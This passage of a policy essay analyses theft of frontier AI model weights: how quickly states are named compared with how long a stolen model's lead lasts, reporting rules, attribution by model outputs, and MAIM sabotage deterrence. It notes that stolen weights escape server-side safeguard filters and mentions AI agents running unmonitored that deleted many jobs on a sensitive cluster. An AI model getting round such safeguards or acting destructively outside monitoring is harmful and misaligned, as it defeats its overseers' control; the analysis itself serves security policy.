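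The August commentary relays Anthropic's argument that stealing a model's weights becomes relatively more attractive as companies check their customers more carefully and make distillation harder. The accusations against Chinese developers in 2026 may therefore have made a theft somewhat more likely.

### What a thief would get

Stolen model weights are useful as soon as the thief can run them, but they lose their advantage much faster than the OPM files did. Analysts had to read those files before they were useful, but the files kept their value because a person's family history and past addresses don't change.

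To run a stolen model, the thief needs compatible software and enough suitable chips. A country whose companies already serve large models has the engineers and probably the chips, so it could be running the model within days or weeks.

The copy would also lack many of the owner's safeguards. Anthropic's Fable 5, which is available to the public, has the same weights as Mythos 5, which only invited customers can use. Anthropic runs extra programs around Fable, but not Mythos, to block dangerous requests. Those programs stay on its servers, so anyone who stole Fable's weights would in effect have Mythos. A US official told the Associated Press that a Mythos model had found weaknesses in highly secure government systems within hours, though it had not necessarily been able to exploit them that quickly (Finley, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government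 systems, official says*).

Like a stolen model, other stolen files can't be taken back, but the victim can sometimes make them less useful. A bank can cancel stolen card numbers. When FireEye lost its testing tools in December 2020, it published hundreds of detection rules so that others could spot and block them. Attacks that use a stolen general-purpose model have no comparable signature for such rules to detect, because the model can write new code for each attack.

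Newer models will overtake the stolen one. The copy will still be able to do everything it could on the first day, but defenders will have better models and will have fixed many of the flaws it can find. The thief's own developers will also eventually build something as good, and from then on the theft no longer gives their country a capability it would otherwise lack.

### How much of the lead passes before anyone is named

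L is the lead, or the time the thief would otherwise have needed to build a model as good as the stolen one, and A is the attribution lag. If the victim notices the theft on the day it happens, A/L is the share of the lead that has passed when a government officially names the thief.

For China, a reasonable starting value for L is the gap between the best American and Chinese models. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimates that Chinese models have been seven months behind on average since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The institute also reports that since January 2026 the best models whose weights anyone can download, many of them Chinese, have been about four months behind those that companies keep private.

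Some other estimates are lower and some are higher. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on 3 December. A week earlier, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could widen the Chinese gap to as much as nine months.

The table shows four lags from the earlier cases divided by these estimates. The 194-day lag for the Exchange attacks is also the median of the seven completed cases, and 360 days is roughly the median when Aurora is included. I count a month as 30.4 days.

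| Lead (L) | Treasury, 22 days | SolarWinds, 128 days | Exchange, 194 days | Median with Aurora, about 360 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 93 days | 24% | 138% | 209% | 387% |
| 4 months | 18% | 105% | 159% | 296% |
| 7 months | 10% | 60% | 91% | 169% |
| 9 months | 8% | 47% | 71% | 131% |
| 14 months | 5% | 30% | 46% | 85% |

If governments took as long to name the thief as they did in the Exchange case, a thief with a seven-month lead would have about 19 days of it left when named. A four-month lead would have run out more than two months before that. Governments acted fast enough to leave more than half of a seven-month lead in only two of the seven completed cases, Treasury and Salt Typhoon.

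These figures understate the delay after a model theft, because they count from discovery and the thief can use the model as soon as it has a copy. A theft that stayed hidden for seven months, as the SolarWinds intrusion did, would use up a seven-month lead before the investigation began.

### Weak points in the calculation

The estimates of L disagree partly because they measure different things. Stanford's 2026 AI Index, quoted by Business Today (2026), concluded that the gap between the two countries had "effectively closed", with the top American model 2.7 per cent ahead in March. But a small difference in scores can take months to make up. In Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the best open model was three points behind the leader on one index, but open models in general took about 4.4 months longer to handle tasks of a given length.

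The estimated gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found that open models were four to six months behind on the public ones and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. Developers can't tune a model to questions they haven't seen, so the longer estimate may be more accurate. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind and said the gap was widening. The Decoder noted that the centre probably has a political agenda, and that independent measurements show a roughly constant gap.

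For a thief that mainly wants to hack, the relevant lead is in hacking ability. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that the best open model, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the level the leading closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. If the lead is 6.5 months, the Exchange lag would use up 98 per cent of it.

All these comparisons use models that the public can test, but a thief might take one that its developer has not released. Anthropic's August report covered an unreleased model it called Model 2, and the blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that its theft would be "extremely bad". If hackers stole a model three months before its release, L would be about three months longer, and the Exchange lag would use up 64 per cent of a ten-month lead instead of 91 per cent of a seven-month one.

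The gap also depends on how much Chinese developers get from the United States. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part and a part derived from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and other routes. If Washington closed those routes, Chinese developers would need longer to match an American model, so a stolen one would be worth more to them.

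The biggest problem with A/L is that the thief can build on the stolen model. The thief's engineers can study its design, train it further, use it to write training data for their own models, or have it help with their research. Some of the gain would then outlast the stolen model.

Suppose the thief's developers normally make one month of progress per month. The theft puts them *L* months ahead, and they then improve the stolen model at a fraction *r* of their normal speed. After *t* months, they are *L* − (1 − *r*)*t* months ahead of where they would have been without the theft.

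- If *r* is 0, they can't improve the model at all, and the gain runs out after L months, as in the table.
- If *r* is 0.5, the gain lasts twice as long. A seven-month lead lasts 14 months, and after 194 days 46 per cent of it has gone instead of 91 per cent.
- If *r* is 1, the gain never shrinks, so A/L no longer measures anything useful.

If *r* were above 1, the stolen model would speed up research so much that the thief's gain would grow. Nobody has published a measurement of *r* for a stolen model. I would guess it is well above 0, since the thief would have capable engineers and months to learn from the design, and perhaps close to 1 for a thief with plenty of chips. A late accusation may therefore still be worth making, because the thief may still have the advantage. That possibility also makes the delay less embarrassing and the theft more serious.

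A/L also gives every day of the lead equal weight, although a spy service might do most of its damage in the first week by using the model to break into other systems before their owners could fix the flaws.

### Responses that can start before anyone is named

Governments and developers can do a good deal before an official public attribution, and some of it before they know who the thief is.

| Response | What they need to know | Must they name the state publicly? |
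| --- | --- | --- |
| Close the breach, change keys, check other copies | How the thief got in | No |
| Warn other developers and owners of vulnerable software | What the thief took, and how | No |
| Restrict chip exports | Which countries could run the model | No |
| Protest in private | Who did it | No |
| Act covertly against the copy | Who has it, and where | No |
| Impose sanctions | Which people or companies to list | In practice, yes |
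| Bring charges | Who did it, with evidence fit for a court | Yes, once the charges are public |
| Issue a joint statement or allied sanctions | A finding that the allies accept | Yes |

Containment can't bring the weights back, but it can stop the same thief from taking the next model, the training code or the research notes that would make the stolen weights easier to improve. The developer also has to work out whether the intruders changed anything, because hackers who can read the weights may be able to alter them or the data used to train the next version.

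Warning others can be the most valuable step after a theft. For example, the NSA reportedly told Microsoft that someone had obtained the agency's hacking tools, and in March 2017 Microsoft released a fix for the flaws the tools exploited. A month later a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tools. In May the WannaCry ransomware used one of them to spread among computers whose owners had not installed the fix. The warning didn't have to wait for the United States to name the thief, which it has never officially done.

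After a model theft, the owner could run its own copy against widely used software and report the flaws it finds. The thief would be doing the same search with the same model, so a developer that kept the theft secret for two months would give the thief a long head start.

Governments can also impose broad restrictions without accusing anyone. Finley reported that in June 2026 the US administration ordered Anthropic to keep all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Such an order does nothing about a copy already abroad. Chip controls might, because the thief needs chips to run the model for many users and to train it further, but they would probably do more to lower *r* than to prevent small-scale use.

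A government must decide who was responsible before it protests privately or acts covertly, but it can reach a private view much faster than it makes an official accusation. American officials needed a fortnight to reach one over SolarWinds, which would use up only about 7 per cent of a seven-month lead.

A government that acts while its finding is still weak risks attacking the wrong country. The United States would have done so if it had sabotaged China on the basis of President Trump's suggestion that China was behind SolarWinds. To undo the theft, covert operators would also have to find every copy of the weights, and those of a large model fit on a few ordinary hard drives. At best, they could disrupt the data centres where the thief runs the model.

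Sanctions come late because the government must publicly name their targets so that banks know whose money to freeze. Prosecutors can file charges in secret, as they did against the APT40 hackers in 2021, but secret charges put no pressure on anyone. Allies would be hard to persuade because the evidence would come from a private company's network and concern a model whose details the company wants to protect.

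### Who has to report stolen weights

The law that made the US Treasury report its breach to Congress covers federal agencies and would not apply to OpenAI or Anthropic. Several newer rules could apply to AI developers.

The European Union has the clearest reporting rule. Its 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, sets out how developers can meet the incident-reporting duty in the EU's AI Act. The code gives them five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, expressly including the theft of model weights, to the EU's AI Office. The report need not become public.

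California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office. But the theft of model weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a spy agency that copied a model and used it quietly would not trigger the reporting duty.

Listed American companies, such as Google's parent Alphabet, must disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. The attorney general can allow a delay for national security reasons, and the government might well ask for one after the theft of a frontier model.

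None of these rules requires the victim to say who committed the theft. They would shorten the time before a government hears of it, but the public could still wait a long time for a name. The deadlines start only when the company knows about the theft. Under the EU rule, officials in Brussels could know about a theft for months before the public does.

### Whether a model theft would be attributed sooner

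Investigators would probably identify the state responsible faster than in the earlier cases. Few states have both hackers good enough to steal a model from a leading AI company and the chips and engineers to make full use of it, so the list of suspects would be short from the start. Investigators would also have more people and money than usual, because a president who learned that a rival had copied the country's best model would want to know within days which rival it was.

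The size of the files also helps. If a developer limits outgoing traffic, copying them takes time and may set off an alarm. At ten megabits per second, a terabyte would take about nine days to copy out. A thief could send it in small pieces, but would have to stay inside the network longer and would leave more traces.

The stolen model's answers might reveal the thief. In January 2024 an unknown user posted a model called Miqu online, and people soon noticed that its answers closely matched those of a private model from the French company Mistral. Within days Mistral's chief executive confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked an older version. Developers can also train a model to give an odd answer to a secret question, then ask that question of any product they suspect of using the model.

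A stolen model can be identified by its outputs only if the thief offers it to the public or lets others use it. If an intelligence service ran its copy in a closed building, outsiders would see no outputs, and the thief could retrain the model to remove the odd answers that would identify it. Similar outputs alone would not prove a theft either, because a model distilled from the original can also produce them.

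Spying for commercial advantage is also easier for Washington to condemn than the OPM breach was. If a Chinese company ended up with the weights, the United States could accuse Beijing without condemning a kind of spying it says it does itself. If only the Chinese military used them, Washington might again be reluctant to accuse Beijing.

The first reason to expect a slower finding is that the theft itself may take a long time to discover. Google took about 19 months to find Ding's copies. Anthropic's August report describes an employee's AI agents working without monitoring on a cluster with very sensitive resources. According to the August commentary, the company found out only because one agent deleted a large number of jobs. The agents were not stealing anything, and the gap was in monitoring AI agents, not the weights themselves. But a thief who only copied files would not have deleted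 any jobs, and so would not have been discovered that way.

An insider would make it harder to identify the state. Employees already have passwords and a reason to be on the network, so they need no malware that investigators could link to a known group. Even after investigators catch the employee, prosecutors must show who gave the orders or received the files. In February 2025, about 14 months after Google found the copies, prosecutors added economic espionage to Ding's original charges of stealing trade secrets.

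The short list of suspects may also be getting longer. Anthropic (2026) reported in its September threat review that the people using AI in cyber operations ranged from state services to lone individuals, in a growing number of countries. Hacktron's break-in at OpenAI is an example of what a small team can now do. A criminal group might steal a model to sell it, and investigators would then have to distinguish the thief from the buyer.

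The theft might also stay secret. A developer that disclosed it would have to tell investors and customers that someone else had its main asset, after admitting publicly that it could not stop state hackers. OpenAI's decision in 2023 not to disclose a breach suggests that a company can persuade itself there is nothing to report. But Google and FireEye both disclosed breaches of their own networks within weeks, and the EU's five-day rule now makes it harder to hide a theft from governments entirely. A government might also want secrecy, either to watch what the thief does with the model or to avoid advertising that someone has it.

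I think the outcome would depend mostly on whether the developer notices the copying and whether the stolen model turns up in public. If both happened, a private finding within weeks and an official one within two or three months seem plausible, which would be faster than for Exchange. If an insider copied the weights for an intelligence service that kept them to itself, the theft, like Aurora, could never have an official culprit.

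### Deterrence when the thief may be unknown

A late punishment can still deter theft. A government considering stealing a model would weigh the expected gain against the expected penalty, and a penalty that is heavy and likely enough counts even if it arrives after the lead has gone. A high A/L means that naming the state comes too late to limit the gain from this theft, but it could still discourage the next one.

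The threat of a penalty deters theft only if it is believable. Most hacking groups in the Columbia study resumed work after they were exposed, and Washington announced no punishment for the OPM breach even after it named China. A state would have reason to doubt that it would be punished for stealing a model. Announcing the penalty in advance might help, but the government would then have to prove who stole the model quickly enough to follow through.

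In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, describe a form of deterrence that relies more on sabotage than on punishment. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Rival states watch one another's AI projects. If one state seems close to a decisive advantage, the others disable its project, with covert cyberattacks if possible and with strikes on data centres if necessary. Since every state expects this, none should try to dominate the rest.

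MAIM doesn't depend on public naming. It is mainly meant for situations where attribution is hardly a problem, because a huge data centre has a known location and owner. Theft removes this advantage because the thief skips the long training run, which is the easiest part of a project to see from outside, and can store copies in several places. The victim must first find out who has the model and where it is running. The threat is therefore weakest when a theft goes undetected.

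Covert sabotage also gives the targeted state an attribution problem. If a training run fails in Shanghai, Chinese officials have to decide whether the cause was a bug, an accident or an American attack, and they may blame the wrong country. The threat of sabotage works only if the targeted state understands who acted and why. Making this clear could require a private message, which would give up some of the secrecy.

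MAIM is also in tension with protecting model weights. States can watch one another's AI projects only if their spies can get into them, and a spy who can read a developer's plans may also be able to copy its model. A government that relies on such access abroad will find it awkward to condemn every intrusion at home. "Superintelligence Strategy", the paper that proposes MAIM, does recommend that developers secure their weights, but mainly to keep them from terrorists and other rogue actors. Security good enough to keep out a rival superpower would also make it harder for that rival to judge whether the project is a threat.

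Critics have focused on whether states could see enough of their rivals' AI progress. In *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubted the comparison with nuclear weapons, since a missile launch is obvious and AI progress is gradual and hard to observe. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argued that watching chips and data centres could miss an advance that comes from better methods, and that a false alarm could lead to an unnecessary attack. The same monitoring would miss the gain from a stolen model, because the thief's capability would jump without any new data centre.

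Hendrycks and Adam Khoja's reply to critics, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), argues that deterrence doesn't require perfect information or an exact red line, and that the critics' alternatives are not safer. Nuclear deterrence supports the first point, since it worked despite some uncertainty about when each side would act. But uncertainty about who crossed a threshold is a bigger problem than uncertainty about where it lies, because a victim that doesn't know who took the weights has nobody to threaten.

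Better security works against every thief, whether or not anyone identifies them. It is also the only measure here that takes effect before L starts to run. Anne Neuberger, the former deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the AI companies could do a lot more and "should frankly be required to". A requirement would deal with one obstacle to the improvements Rosen lists, which is that a developer that accepted slower work alone would lose ground to its competitors. Rosen also wants the government to share classified threat assessments with the companies, which would let them learn which hackers are interested in them before a theft, when the name is most useful.
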